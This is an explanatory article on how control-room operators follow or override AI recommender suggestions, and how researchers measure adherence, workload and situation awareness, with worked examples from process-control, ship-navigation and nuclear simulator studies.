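# Following and overriding AI suggestions: operators' adherence, workload and awareness

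## What does it mean to follow or override a machine's suggestion?

People who run chemical plants, power grids and air traffic increasingly work with automated systems that suggest actions they are free to take or not. In a control-room experiment reported in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024), participants who followed such suggestions more closely performed better and understood the situation better, but also had a higher workload. This was a single small experiment with 47 students who knew little about process control, and only about half of them had the AI system.

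In one of that experiment's emergencies, the automatic pressure control on a methanol tank fails. The nitrogen that normally maintains the pressure stops flowing in while a pump keeps running, so the pressure begins to drop. If air gets into the tank, the atmosphere inside can become flammable. An alarm goes off, and someone has to set the nitrogen flow by hand. Next to the ordinary procedures on the screen, a suggestion box shows the probable cause, a short version of the steps to take and an exact value for the controller.

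The person at that desk is the *operator*, who supervises and controls the process and is responsible for the final decision. The software behind the box is a *recommender*, which suggests an action and leaves the operator to carry it out. *Workload* is the demand a task makes on a person relative to their mental and physical capacity, so the same alarm can create more workload for a trainee than for a veteran. *Situation awareness* means perceiving what is happening (the pressure is falling), understanding what it means (the nitrogen has stopped) and anticipating what comes next (air will get into the tank if nobody acts). An operator who copies a number off the screen can set the flow correctly with very little situation awareness.

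An operator *overrides* a suggestion by doing something different from what the recommender suggests. *Adherence* is how closely an operator's actions match the suggestions, measured over many decisions or as a distance from a suggested value. If the box suggests a flow of 60 units and the operator sets 57, the distance is 3, but a researcher counting overrides has to decide whether this is one. In the experiment, participants who agreed with a suggestion were supposed to press an "acknowledge" button and then carry it out. The button moved no valve, so a participant could acknowledge a suggestion and then do something else. When the suggested number fell outside the range that a second model computed, the box showed only the range, and "following" then presumably meant choosing any value inside it.

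### The operator's options

Yes and no are only two of the possible answers. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, propose a framework for human oversight of AI systems and work it through for air traffic control, where software predicts the paths of aircraft and recommends ways out of a coming conflict between two of them. The controller in their example can do any of the following:

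- accept the recommendation as it is;
- override it and use his or her own judgement;
- modify it, for instance by adjusting the parameters of the proposed solution;
- seek verification from pilots, supervisors or ground staff;
- switch off a particular AI function for a time and go back to manual procedures, if the risk looks high;
- escalate the matter to technical support, or log it for later evaluation.

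The researchers made up this illustration to try out their framework, and it contains no figures on how often controllers do any of these things. But it shows how much a simple count of "followed" and "overrode" leaves out. Such a count treats an operator who checks the pressure trend, phones the supervisor and then sets the suggested flow the same as one who types the number in without checking anything else.

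The example also gives ordinary reasons for not accepting a suggestion. A proposed solution may settle one conflict between aircraft and create another, or the controller may have information that the software lacks. But a controller who has the formal right to override may still be unable to do so. According to Gaube and colleagues, intervention depends on authority, skill, willingness and a correct understanding of the situation, and on whether it is feasible at that moment, given the time and mental effort it takes. They list a controller's heavy workload among the reasons oversight may fail.

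Some recommenders offer the operator several options instead of a single suggestion. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes GridOptions, a tool already used in the control room of a transmission system operator, a company that runs a high-voltage grid. An overloaded line can set off a chain of failures and, at worst, a large blackout. GridOptions offers several plans for preventing overloads up to 24 hours ahead. Each plan strikes a different balance between the security of the grid and the complexity of the measures, and the tool presents the advantages and disadvantages so that the human operator can easily compare them. The human operator then chooses a plan and carries it out.

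Overriding here would mean doing something that is not on the list, so an operator who picks the third plan out of five has not overridden the system. The current version does not let operators enter a plan of their own and compare it with the rest. A high rate of following would therefore be rather uninformative, since a list of varied plans will often include something close to what the operator had in mind. Leyli-abadi and colleagues argue that evidence for and against several options reduces both excessive and insufficient use of advice. That is plausible, but their paper is conceptual and does not measure operators' behaviour.

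### Compliance and reliance

Most of the time in a control room, the recommender has nothing to suggest, and the operator responds to that as well. Meyer, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, distinguished two responses to a warning system. *Compliance* is acting when the system signals. *Reliance* is refraining from action when it gives no signal. Drnec, Marathe and colleagues (2016), in *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*, apply *compliance* to recommendations as well as alarms. They like both terms because these describe observable behaviour and don't require guessing how much the person trusts the machine.

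An operator who sets the nitrogen flow at the methanol tank because a suggestion appears in the box is complying with the machine. One who leaves the tank alone all morning because the box is empty is relying on it. Drnec and colleagues call it over-compliance when a person accepts every suggestion without confirming it, and over-reliance when a person takes the absence of an alarm as proof that all is well and stops watching.

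Different machine faults reduce compliance and reliance. False alarms reduce compliance because people take time to verify each alarm before they respond. Missed hazards reduce reliance because people go back to checking for themselves. In some experiments false alarms reduced both, but the distinction still matters for interpreting any study of adherence, because a measure of how closely people follow suggestions captures only compliance. It does not show whether someone who follows every suggestion exactly is also watching the plant between suggestions.

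The literature on AI advice also uses "reliance" more loosely, to mean taking advice at all. The term *appropriate reliance* comes from that literature and means following advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong.

### Right advice and wrong advice

An operator can follow or override a suggestion, and the suggestion can be correct or wrong, which gives four outcomes. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) calls them correct adherence (following a correct suggestion), detrimental override (rejecting a correct one), detrimental adherence (following a wrong one) and corrective override (rejecting a wrong one). *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) measured these outcomes in an experiment with a simulated ship. In it, 72 psychology students had to avoid a collision with another vessel while an automated aid recommended turning left or right. The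 aid was correct on 28 of the 32 trials that called for a turn, and on the other four it recommended the opposite of the best manoeuvre. The students knew that the aid was imperfect but not how imperfect.

| Pharmer and colleagues, experiment 1 | Participant followed | Participant overrode |
|---|---|---|
| Advice right (28 trials) | Correct adherence: 72% | Detrimental override: 28% |
| Advice wrong (4 trials) | Detrimental adherence: 68% | Corrective override: 32% |

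The students followed wrong advice almost as often as right advice. Based on the percentages in the table, they responded appropriately on about 67% of the turn trials, while a student who followed every recommendation would have reached 87.5%. Overriding correct advice also made passing less safe. Students who followed it passed the other ship at an average distance of about 61 pixels on the screen, compared with about 32 for those who overrode it.

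Operators in this experiment should have followed the aid more often, but only because the aid was good. Had it been wrong on 28 trials and right on four, an operator who always followed it would have made the worse turn 87.5% of the time and still had perfect adherence. If operators cannot tell right advice from wrong, whether they should follow it depends on how often the advice is right compared with how often they would be right alone, and adherence measures neither rate.

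An operator who can tell right recommendations from wrong ones does better than one who always follows or always overrides. The 56 participants in the second ship experiment could do this to some degree. Their aid was right on 24 of 32 turn trials, and they followed 75% of its right recommendations and 57% of its wrong ones. Better scores do not always come from better discrimination. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* used an AI model that was right in 75% of cases, so always following it would have scored 75%. Appropriate reliance rose from 61.8% to 66.9% as the display became richer, but participants became no better at distinguishing correct advice from incorrect.

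Researchers also have to decide what counts as right advice. Pharmer and colleagues judged a turn by safety, efficiency and the rules of navigation taken together. In their second experiment, on the trials where the advice was wrong by this standard, participants who followed it passed the other ship at a distance of 56 to 58 pixels, and participants who overrode it passed at about 21. Judged by distance alone, the "wrong" advice was safer, which is odd enough to raise doubts about the table's labels. In the control-room experiment, Abbas and colleagues treated the suggested value as optimal. Under that assumption, every departure from the advice is an error, so no override can count as a correction.

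Researchers disagree about what an operator should do with a good but fallible recommender. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how reliance is measured, defines appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect and act accordingly. People who accept everything from an accurate system may perform well, but on this view they are merely complying. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) objects to grading people by outcomes in this way, since nobody knows at the moment of decision whether the advice will prove right. It proposes a separate notion, "strategy-graded" reliance, under which deferring is appropriate whenever the AI can be expected to do better than the person. Suppose an operator would be right seven times in ten and the recommender is right nine times in ten. Following every time is appropriate by the strategy standard, but the outcome standard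 still counts the one case in ten where the recommender is wrong as over-reliance. The strategy standard seems fairer for judging the operator, but it doesn't measure how often the operator catches the recommender's errors, which matters to a plant that keeps a human in charge partly for that purpose.

An operator can match a suggestion without following it. An experienced operator might have set the nitrogen flow to 60 even without a suggestion. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) addresses this by checking whether a person's initial decision changes after the advice. If the initial decision already agreed with the AI, the case does not count as evidence for or against reliance, because the person may have used the advice or just thought the same.

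Researchers often describe three problems with how people use automation. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept automated advice instead of checking other available information. *Complacency* is monitoring an automated system less than its reliability warrants, and *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* adds that most definitions also require the poor monitoring to lead to a performance failure. *Disuse* is the opposite problem, rejecting advice without good reason. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* reports that most studies find people use the advice of alarm systems less than they should, often so much less that the person and system together detect less than the system would alone.

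### Three questions that are easy to merge

The claim about close followers sits in the middle of three questions, and each of them calls for a different comparison.

- *What does having a recommender do?* To find out, give the suggestion box to some operators and withhold it from others, then compare the two groups, including those members of the first group who ignore the box.
- *What does following it closely do?* Here everyone has the box, and the comparison is between people who stay near its suggestions and people who stray. Unless the researcher controls how closely each person follows, the participants sort themselves. A student who understands the plant may land near the suggested value because of that understanding, and then good awareness produces the adherence instead of the other way round.
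- *What does workload do to following?* This needs a change in the load, such as a second alarm on top of the first, and a record of whether operators then take more of the advice or less.

The effect of having an AI system is a separate question from the effect of following it closely, and an answer to one can't be used as an answer to the other. In their discussion of the control-room results, Abbas and colleagues report that the group with the AI system had a lower task load and lower situation awareness than the group without it. Among those who had the system, operators who followed it closely had a higher workload and better awareness than those who followed it less closely. These findings could both be true, but treating one or the other as "the effect of AI advice" would lead to opposite conclusions.

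The direction of cause is also unclear. Participants who followed the suggestions closely may have worked harder because keeping up with a changing suggestion takes effort. Or participants who were already struggling may have relied more on the suggestions, which would fit Drnec and colleagues' observation that automation bias and complacency tend to increase under high workload. Either explanation would predict a correlation between workload and adherence within one group of participants.

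## How is adherence to advice measured?

Researchers have to quantify adherence before they can correlate it with workload or anything else. Several methods exist, and they can give the same operator quite different scores.

### Agreement and switching

The *agreement rate* is the share of decisions in which a person's final choice matches the system's advice. It is easy to measure because it requires only a log of what the system suggested and what the person did. Eight of the 22 experiments on AI advice reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* used it.

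But an operator who agrees with advice would often have made the same choice without it. Suppose an operator faces 100 cases, each with two options, such as opening a valve or leaving it shut. Working alone, the operator would choose correctly in 70 cases and the AI in 80. Their errors are independent, meaning that the AI is equally likely to be wrong whether the operator is right or wrong. They are then both right in 56 cases (70% of 80) and both wrong in 6 (30% of 20). Because there are only two options, they also agree when both are wrong, so an operator who never saw the advice would still have an agreement rate of 62%.

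That baseline rises with skill. An operator who is right in 90 of 100 cases unaided would agree with the same AI in 74 of them, again without looking at its suggestions. So when the AI is usually right, good operators will often agree with it, and agreement will probably correlate positively with performance even if nobody takes any advice.

Most experiments avoid this problem by having participants answer before they see the advice and then letting them revise. In the same review, 20 of the 22 experiments used a procedure with two or more steps. The *switching rate* is the share of cases in which the person changed to the AI's answer, counting only those where the initial answer differed from the advice (38 of the 100 here). *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) includes the same restriction in its definition of reliance, which is the probability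 that a person chooses the AI's recommendation, given that it differs from the person's own.

The restriction leaves out some effects of advice. An operator who already meant to open the valve may open it sooner, or skip a check, because the AI agrees, and neither change affects the switching rate. Answering twice also changes the task, because participants have to think about the case before they see the advice. An operator with a suggestion box on the screen can read the suggestion first. A switching rate from the laboratory may therefore be a poor guide to behaviour in a control room.

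### Weight of advice

When the answer is a number, people can go part of the way towards the advice. *Weight of advice* expresses how far they go:

weight of advice = (final answer − initial answer) / (advice − initial answer)

If an operator first intends to set a flow of 40, sees a suggestion of 60 and then sets 55, the weight is (55 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 0.75. A weight of zero means that the operator ignored the advice, and a weight of one means that the operator adopted it completely. (The appendix of *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* prints the fraction upside down, which would make this example 1.33.)

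Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024), in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, measured the weight of advice when the advice came from a machine. Their 89 participants used a slider to estimate the proportions of blue and orange pixels in arrays, saw a recommendation, estimated again and then saw the true proportion. In the first phase, the recommendations were off by 0.75 percentage points on average and the participants' first estimates were off by about 3. The mean weight of advice in that phase was 0.57. When the researchers raised the recommendations' average error to 5 points, the weight fell to 0.32. It recovered only to 0.46 once the recommendations were accurate again.

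The participants adjusted in the right direction, but they gave the good advice too little weight. In the first phase, copying the advice would have given an error of 0.75, while their own second estimates were off by 1.58. Detecting this underweighting requires comparing the weight they gave the advice with the best weight, which depends on how accurate the person and the machine are.

Different kinds of behaviour can also produce the same mean weight. Studies of this type typically report a mean of about 0.3. That could come from people who move about a third of the way towards the advice each time or, as Love and colleagues point out, from people who ignore it 70% of the time and adopt it completely the other 30%. In a plant, an operator who disregards most suggestions is a different problem from one who sets every valve a third of the way to the suggested value.

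Because the measure is a fraction, it becomes unstable when the advice is close to the initial answer. If the two are equal, the denominator is zero and the weight is undefined. If they are nearly equal, small changes in the operator's answer can produce extreme weights. For example, an operator who starts at 59, sees a suggestion of 60 and sets 57 has a weight of −2. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) notes this instability and that weights can fall below zero or above one.

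How often weights are undefined or fall outside the range from zero to one depends a lot on the task. In the first study of *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?*, 0.67% of the weights were undefined and another 2.67% were out of range. The researchers replaced the out-of-range weights with zero or one, whichever was nearer, which is common practice. In a study by Love and colleagues, 26% were out of range, probably because people can't place a mouse pointer precisely on a slider. Replacing those values produced peaks at zero and one that were absent from the raw data. A reader could easily have taken these peaks as evidence that people either ignore advice or follow it completely.

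*Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* uses absolute differences in both the numerator and the denominator, so the result is never negative, but it also doesn't show whether the operator moved toward the advice or away from it. An operator who moves from 40 to 25 after advice of 60 would get 0.75, the same as one who moves from 40 to 55.

Earlier experiments summarised in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* found that people give less weight to advice the further it lies from their first estimate. If this is right, a novice whose first guesses are far off could give advice less weight than an expert does without being more sceptical of the machine. Love and colleagues found less of this effect. In at least one of the two phases with accurate advice, 77 of their 89 participants were best described as moving a fixed fraction of the distance towards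 the advice, however far away it was, but only 36 fitted that description in both phases.

They suggest plotting each shift against the distance to the advice and using the slope of the fitted line as the measure. This avoids dividing by tiny distances and discards no data. *Mixed-effects regression weights for advice taking and related phenomena* (Rebholz, Biella and Hutter, 2024) also proposes replacing the ratio with regression weights, using a regression that allows for differences between people and between tasks.

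### Settings, clicks and gaze

Control rooms usually have no record of an operator's initial answer, so researchers use what the plant's computers log. They can, for example, measure how far the value the operator set was from the value the recommender suggested. The deviation score in the control-room experiment by Abbas and colleagues is based on this idea.

Distance from the suggestion captures partial following, but it ignores what the operator would have chosen without advice. If the system suggests 60, Anna, who would have set 58 unaided, sets 57, and Ben, who would have set 30, sets 50. Anna looks like the closer follower because she is 3 units from the suggestion and Ben is 10. Yet she moved slightly away from the advice (a weight of −0.5), while Ben moved two thirds of the way towards it.

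A three-unit difference between the suggested and entered values may be trivial on one valve but dangerous on another, so distances from different controllers need a common scale before they are averaged. The suggestion also changes with the state of the plant. If it moves from 60 to 70 while an operator is typing 60, the distance jumps from 0 to 10, and the operator appears to doubt the advice when they were only slow to enter it.

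Counting presses of an "acknowledge" button is even simpler. A press indicates that the operator noticed the suggestion and was willing to declare agreement with it. But operators can press the button without following the suggestion, or follow it without pressing the button. The second seems especially likely in an emergency, when operators have an obvious reason to skip a button that has no effect on the process. The count could then fall as workload rises, even if operators followed just as much advice as before.

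Eye tracking records when and for how long a person looks at the suggestion panel. Abbas and colleagues collected eye-tracking data along with process logs, smartwatch readings and questionnaires, and compared participants by whether they used the on-screen procedures, the AI support or both for information. Gaze data can help distinguish an operator who never saw a suggestion from one who read it and decided against it, which a log of valve settings can't do. But looking at a suggestion doesn't mean following it. A long look could come from careful checking or from confusion, and an experienced operator might take in a number at a glance. Clicks and gaze data are therefore more useful alongside a record of what the operator did than in place of one.

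### Telling good advice from bad

None of these measures accounts for whether the advice was right. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) treats switching and weight of advice as descriptions of how people rely on AI, and *appropriate* reliance as harder to measure.

Adherence can be measured using signal detection theory, which psychologists use to describe how people tell a signal from noise. *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (2025) sets out the usual terms. Saying yes to a signal is a hit, saying yes to noise is a false alarm, overlooking a signal is a miss, and rejecting noise is a correct rejection. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applies this to advice-taking by treating a correct suggestion as the signal and following a suggestion as saying yes. The *hit rate* (HR) is then the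 share of correct suggestions that a person follows, and the *false-alarm rate* (FAR) is the share of wrong suggestions that the person follows. Both rates cover only cases in which the person's initial answer differed from the AI's.

From these two rates Berger and colleagues calculate two further quantities:

- *Discrimination*, d′ = z(HR) − z(FAR), is the ability to tell correct advice from wrong advice. Zero means no ability at all.
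- *Response bias*, c = −½ [z(HR) + z(FAR)], is the general tendency to accept or reject advice, whatever its quality. A positive value means that the person leans towards rejecting it.

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.75) is about 0.67.

They then give a formula for how often a person with an AI adviser ends up right. Writing H for the accuracy of the person alone and A for that of the AI:

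accuracy = H × A + H × (1 − A) × (1 − FAR) + (1 − H) × A × HR

The product H × A covers cases where the person and the AI are both right. The middle term covers cases where only the person is right and rejects the AI's advice. The last term covers cases where only the AI is right and the person takes its advice. Cases where both are wrong add nothing. The formula assumes that there are two options, that the errors are independent and that people stick to their answer whenever the AI agrees with it.

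In the example of 100 cases, the operator and the AI disagree in 38. The AI is right in 24 of these, which are 80% of the operator's 30 errors, and the operator is right in the other 14. Two operators, Carla and David, have the same unaided accuracy. Carla follows 18 of the 24 correct suggestions and 1 of the 14 wrong ones, while David follows 12 of the correct suggestions and 7 of the wrong ones.

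| | Carla | David |
|---|---|---|
| Correct suggestions followed | 18 of 24 | 12 of 24 |
| Wrong suggestions followed | 1 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| Switching rate | 19 of 38 (50%) | 19 of 38 (50%) |
| Agreement rate | 81% | 81% |
| Hit rate | 75% | 50% |
| False-alarm rate | 7% | 50% |
| Discrimination (d′) | 2.14 | 0 |
| Response bias (c) | 0.40 | 0 |
| Correct final decisions | 87 | 75 |

Carla's total is 56 + 13 + 18 = 87, and David's is 56 + 7 + 12 = 75. Their agreement and switching rates are identical, so a study that recorded only those would rate them as equally adherent. But Carla does better than she or the AI would alone. David does no better than chance when he and the AI disagree, and he would reach 80 by always following its suggestions.

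Guo and colleagues separate two reasons operators fall short, which are following too many or too few suggestions and following the wrong ones. If the displays held enough information to resolve every disagreement correctly, a perfect operator would get 94 cases right, since only the 6 shared errors would remain. An operator who follows exactly 19 suggestions can get at most 89 right, by choosing all 19 from the 24 correct ones. Carla and David therefore each lose 5 cases by following too few suggestions. Carla loses 2 more by choosing the wrong suggestions, and David loses 14 more.

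Other studies report much the same quantities under different names. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses "relative AI reliance" and "relative self-reliance", which in a task with two options are the hit rate and one minus the false-alarm rate. Papers also calculate over-reliance with different denominators, so their rates may not be comparable. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) defines it as the share of wrong suggestions that people switch to, which would be 7 out of 14, or 50%, for David. The appendix of *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* divides by all the disagreements instead, which gives 7 out of 38, or 18%.

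Berger and colleagues applied their model to ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. When people disagreed with the AI, they adopted its answer only 34% of the time if it was right, and kept their own 80% of the time if it was wrong. From these averages, the formulas give a d′ of roughly 0.4 and a c of roughly 0.6, which means that people could barely tell good advice from bad and rejected most of both. Since the AIs were right in 77% of cases, rejecting so much advice hurt people's accuracy.

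Which of the two problems matters more depends on the task. In a test on detecting deceptive hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%, so people could have improved a lot by simply accepting more advice. In a test on judging the sentiment of book reviews, people alone were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%, so they could have improved only by getting much better at telling good advice from bad.

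The paper's remedy is to stop giving advice. A person and an AI judge each case independently, and if they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. This beat the adviser arrangement in all ten datasets, by about 4.5 percentage points overall. In the example of 100 cases, it would yield 82.6 correct decisions on average, more than David and fewer than Carla. It would also require consulting a colleague 38 times. None of the datasets involved process control, where a colleague may not be free when an alarm sounds.

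Signal detection measures need a fair number of cases in which the advice is wrong, but good recommenders are rarely wrong. In the first ship experiment by Pharmer and colleagues, each participant saw only four wrong recommendations, so an individual's rate of following them could take only five values. If that rate is zero, d′ is infinite. Some researchers instead use A′, which needs no z-scores and runs from 0.5 for no discrimination to 1 for perfect discrimination, but it is still imprecise with so few trials.

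The extra effort still seems worthwhile. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that accuracy and agreement rates do not show whether an AI system's design has changed how much evidence people require before deciding, and reports that experts in the field were affected too.

### What a study has to record

To calculate all of this, a researcher needs the person's initial judgement, the advice, the final action and the correct answer for every case.

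Researchers have found partial substitutes for a missing initial judgement. In one of the datasets that Berger and colleagues used, 21 endoscopists diagnosed 504 video clips without advice and then again with advice at least two weeks later. Some of their answers would presumably have changed in that time even without advice. Four other datasets had no initial judgements, so Berger and colleagues compared people who had advice with a separate group who had none. If 40% of the unaided group and 25% of the aided group disagree with a correct AI on some case, the estimated hit rate is the 15-point difference divided by 40, or 0.375. Both methods give only estimates, because nobody can observe one person making the same decision both with and without support. *Should I Stay or Should I Show?* (Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a problem of causal inference.

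Adherence is harder to measure in continuous control. Most of the measures come from tasks with separate cases and fixed answers, and only one of the 22 experiments in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* asked participants for a numerical value. An operator at the methanol tank does not state an initial judgement, and the current valve position is a poor substitute because nobody chose it for the new situation. What counts as one decision is also unclear. Five small adjustments that end at the suggested value could count as following one suggestion, or as four overrides and an acceptance. Each adjustment also changes the plant, which changes the next suggestion, so two operators who respond differently to the first suggestion soon face different situations and receive different advice.

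Correctness is also hard to judge, because several settings may bring the pressure back and each takes time to show an effect. If the suggested value is treated as optimal, as it was in the control-room experiment, researchers cannot calculate a false-alarm rate.

A simulator could pause before a suggestion appears and have participants state what they would do, but this would interrupt the work being studied. Using an unaided group as the baseline is less intrusive. If operators without a recommender set the flow to 50 on average, operators with one set it to 57, and the advice is 60, then the group with the recommender has moved 70% of the way to the advice. The control-room experiment had an unaided group, but its claim about close followers concerns differences between individuals, and a group average doesn't show what any one operator would have done without the recommender.

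## How are workload and situation awareness measured, and how do they relate?

Researchers can study adherence through a plant's computer logs, but they have to measure workload and situation awareness by asking people about them, testing people or inferring them from bodily signals. The choice of method can change how workload and situation awareness appear to be related.

### Rating workload

The most popular measure of workload is *NASA-TLX*, a questionnaire that Hart and Staveland published in 1988. Researchers first used it in aviation. After a task, the person rates mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand (time pressure), effort and frustration from low to high, and performance from good to poor, each on a scale from 0 to 100. Poor performance adds to the workload score, so people who believe they did badly score higher even if the task was easy.

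Researchers combine the six ratings in one of two ways. In the original method, the person also picks, from each of the 15 possible pairs of scales, the one that contributed more to the workload. A scale's weight is the number of times the person picked it, from 0 to 5. The overall score is the sum of each rating times its weight, divided by 15. Many researchers skip the pairs and take the plain mean. Suppose an operator rates mental demand at 80 and everything else at 40. The plain mean is 46.7. If the operator picks mental demand in all five of its pairs, the weighted score is (5 × 80 + 10 × 40) / 15 = 53.3.

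Either way, a single number can hide changes that cancel out. Hughes, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Supplemental Exploratory Analyses of Sensitivity of Workload Measures*, reanalysed four experiments for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Participants in a simulated nuclear control room dealt with a loss of all alternating-current power. They did "checking" tasks (looking at an instrument once), "detection" tasks (watching a gauge continuously for a change) and "response implementation" tasks (finding a control and operating it). These are the average ratings from the first experiment, with 81 students:

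| NASA-TLX scale | Checking | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 46 | 50 |
| Physical demand | 13 | 21 |
| Temporal demand | 44 | 35 |
| Effort | 40 | 41 |
| Frustration | 29 | 51 |
| Performance (high = poor) | 38 | 35 |
| Overall (plain mean) | 35 | 39 |

The students found watching a gauge much more frustrating than checking an instrument, but less hurried, and their overall workload score was only 4 points higher for watching. When a study of AI advice reports a higher workload in one group, it matters whether people in that group were thinking harder or were just more frustrated.

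### Bodily signals and second tasks

A questionnaire gives one score after the event and depends on what people notice about themselves. Bodily signals can be measured continuously, so they can show that an operator was overloaded for two minutes in the middle of an otherwise easy half hour. The pupils widen with mental effort, but they also respond to light and emotion, so their size is hard to interpret in a room with changing screens. Heart rate usually rises with mental effort too. Skin conductance rises when people sweat, which they do under stress as well as effort.

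Hughes and colleagues compared how sensitive several measures were to the difference between the detection and checking tasks. They used Cohen's d, the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. A positive value here means the measure was higher during detection.

| Participants | NASA-TLX overall | Oxygen in the right prefrontal cortex | Heart rate |
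|---|---|---|---|
| 81 students, desktop | 0.22 | 0.53 | −0.42 |
| 71 students, touchscreen | 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| 18 former operators, touchscreen | 0.93 | 1.11 | 0.12 |
| 30 former operators, full-scale analogue control room | not measured by task | 0.40 | −0.41 |

Blood oxygen at the front of the brain, measured with infrared sensors on the forehead, rose in all four experiments. Heart rate fell in two and rose in two. Hughes and colleagues point out that the participants had to talk and move about, both of which affect the heart. An operator in a real emergency would do the same, so a smartwatch reading from a control room is weak evidence about mental workload unless the researchers account for talking and movement.

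The questionnaire distinguished the tasks much better among former operators than among students. Former operators rated checking at 11 on average, compared with 30 for students using a touchscreen, although the two groups' brain oxygen responded similarly. Experience may have made the work easier, but Hughes and colleagues also suggest that experienced people may become less aware of how hard they are working, which would make their low ratings misleading.

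Two later experiments from the same research programme compared different levels of automation in a simulated nuclear control room. Watkins, Grasso and colleagues, in *Effects of Automation Level and Task Demands on Workload, Performance, and Trust*, report that more automation did not consistently reduce workload. One version waited for the operator's consent before acting, while the other acted unless the operator intervened. The second gave the operator less to do, yet in some scenarios it increased time pressure and rated workload, particularly on simpler tasks. Bodily measures also showed some effects that the ratings did not.

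Researchers can measure workload by adding a *secondary task*, such as pressing a key whenever a light comes on. If people respond more slowly, the main task has presumably left them less spare capacity. This measure is more objective than a rating, but the extra task adds work, and some people will neglect the plant to answer the light. Researchers can reduce that problem by choosing a task that already belongs to the job, such as answering a routine call.

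Bodily signals pose a further problem in studies of both workload and awareness, because researchers use the same signals to measure both. *A Dynamic Bayesian and Machine Learning Framework* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2026) includes skin conductance and pupil changes in a model of nuclear operators' situation awareness. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of 14 earlier reviews, cites three studies that compared heart rate with scores on an awareness test. In two of them, people with a higher average heart rate scored better. So researchers can't tell from a faster pulse alone whether someone has more workload, more awareness or both.

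### Testing awareness

The best-known test of situation awareness is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or *SAGAT*, which Endsley introduced in 1988. It works like this:

1. Before the experiment, the researchers analyse the task and write questions about what an operator needs to know. For the methanol tank, they might ask what the pressure is now, why it is falling and whether it will drop below the alarm limit in the next two minutes. These cover perception, understanding and anticipation.
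2. At a moment that the participant can't predict, the simulation freezes and the displays go blank.
3. The participant answers from memory.
4. The simulation resumes, and later it freezes again.
5. The researchers compare the answers with what was really happening and calculate the share that were correct, either for each question or for each of the three levels.

The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) leaves the simulation running and the displays visible. Durso, Hackworth and colleagues (1999), in *Situation Awareness As a Predictor of Performance*, used it with 12 air traffic control instructors handling simulated traffic. From time to time a telephone line rang, and when the controller answered, an experimenter asked a question with two possible answers, such as which of two aircraft was lower or whether two aircraft would come into conflict. A timer ran from the question to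 the answer, and a quick answer counted as good awareness.

SAGAT tests what operators remember, whereas SPAM also lets them score well by knowing where to look. A controller does not need to memorise an aircraft's call sign if it is always on the screen, and Durso and colleagues note that controllers sometimes do surprisingly badly on SAGAT questions about such details. With an AI recommender, however, an operator might read the answer straight off the suggestion box, and SPAM could then reward quick reading more than an understanding of the plant.

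SPAM is also harder to separate from workload. A busy operator answers more slowly, which looks like poor awareness, but can also let the phone ring until things calm down, which makes the score look better than it should. Some researchers measure workload by how long the operator takes to accept the question, which makes the call a secondary task as well.

Endsley's 2021 meta-analysis, which *Measuring Situation Awareness* summarises, favours SAGAT. SAGAT detected an expected difference in awareness in 85.5% of 152 studies, and in 94% of the 64 studies that used it as intended. SPAM detected one in 64% of studies. SPAM harmed performance or increased workload in 6 of the 15 studies that checked for this, while SAGAT did so in none of 11. However, Endsley was evaluating her own method. The percentages also need some caution because a study with more participants is more likely to detect a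 difference, and a test that finds no difference may be right if the theory that predicted one was wrong. Reviewers disagree about how disruptive SAGAT's freezes are, and freezes are impossible in a working chemical plant.

Even a good test can mislead if researchers combine all its questions into one score. In the experiment by Durso and colleagues, controllers who knew more about the future of the traffic had fewer actions left to perform at the end, a sign of efficient control, while those who knew more about the present had more left. The result is tentative because there were only 12 participants, but it suggests that someone can concentrate on the current situation at the expense of what comes next. For example, an operator who checks the pressure every few seconds might answer questions about it very well without having a plan for the tank.

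### Rating awareness

Researchers can also simply ask people how aware they were. In the Situation Awareness Rating Technique, or *SART*, which Taylor published in 1990, participants rate three things, usually after the task and on scales from 1 to 7:

- *demand*, or how much the situation required of their attention;
- *supply*, or how much attention they had available and gave to it;
- *understanding*, or how well they grasped the situation.

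A longer version has ten items in the same three groups. The standard formula is:

SART = understanding − (demand − supply)

Suppose an operator dealing with one alarm rates understanding at 5, demand at 3 and supply at 5. The SART score is 5 − (3 − 5) = 7. A second alarm then raises the demand rating to 6, while the other two ratings stay the same. The score falls to 5 − (6 − 5) = 4, even though the operator reports understanding the situation as well as before.

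SART therefore includes workload by construction. The second alarm will probably also raise the operator's NASA-TLX ratings, which also cover demand. A researcher who compares the two scores may then report that workload reduces awareness, when the operator has only rated the same demand twice.

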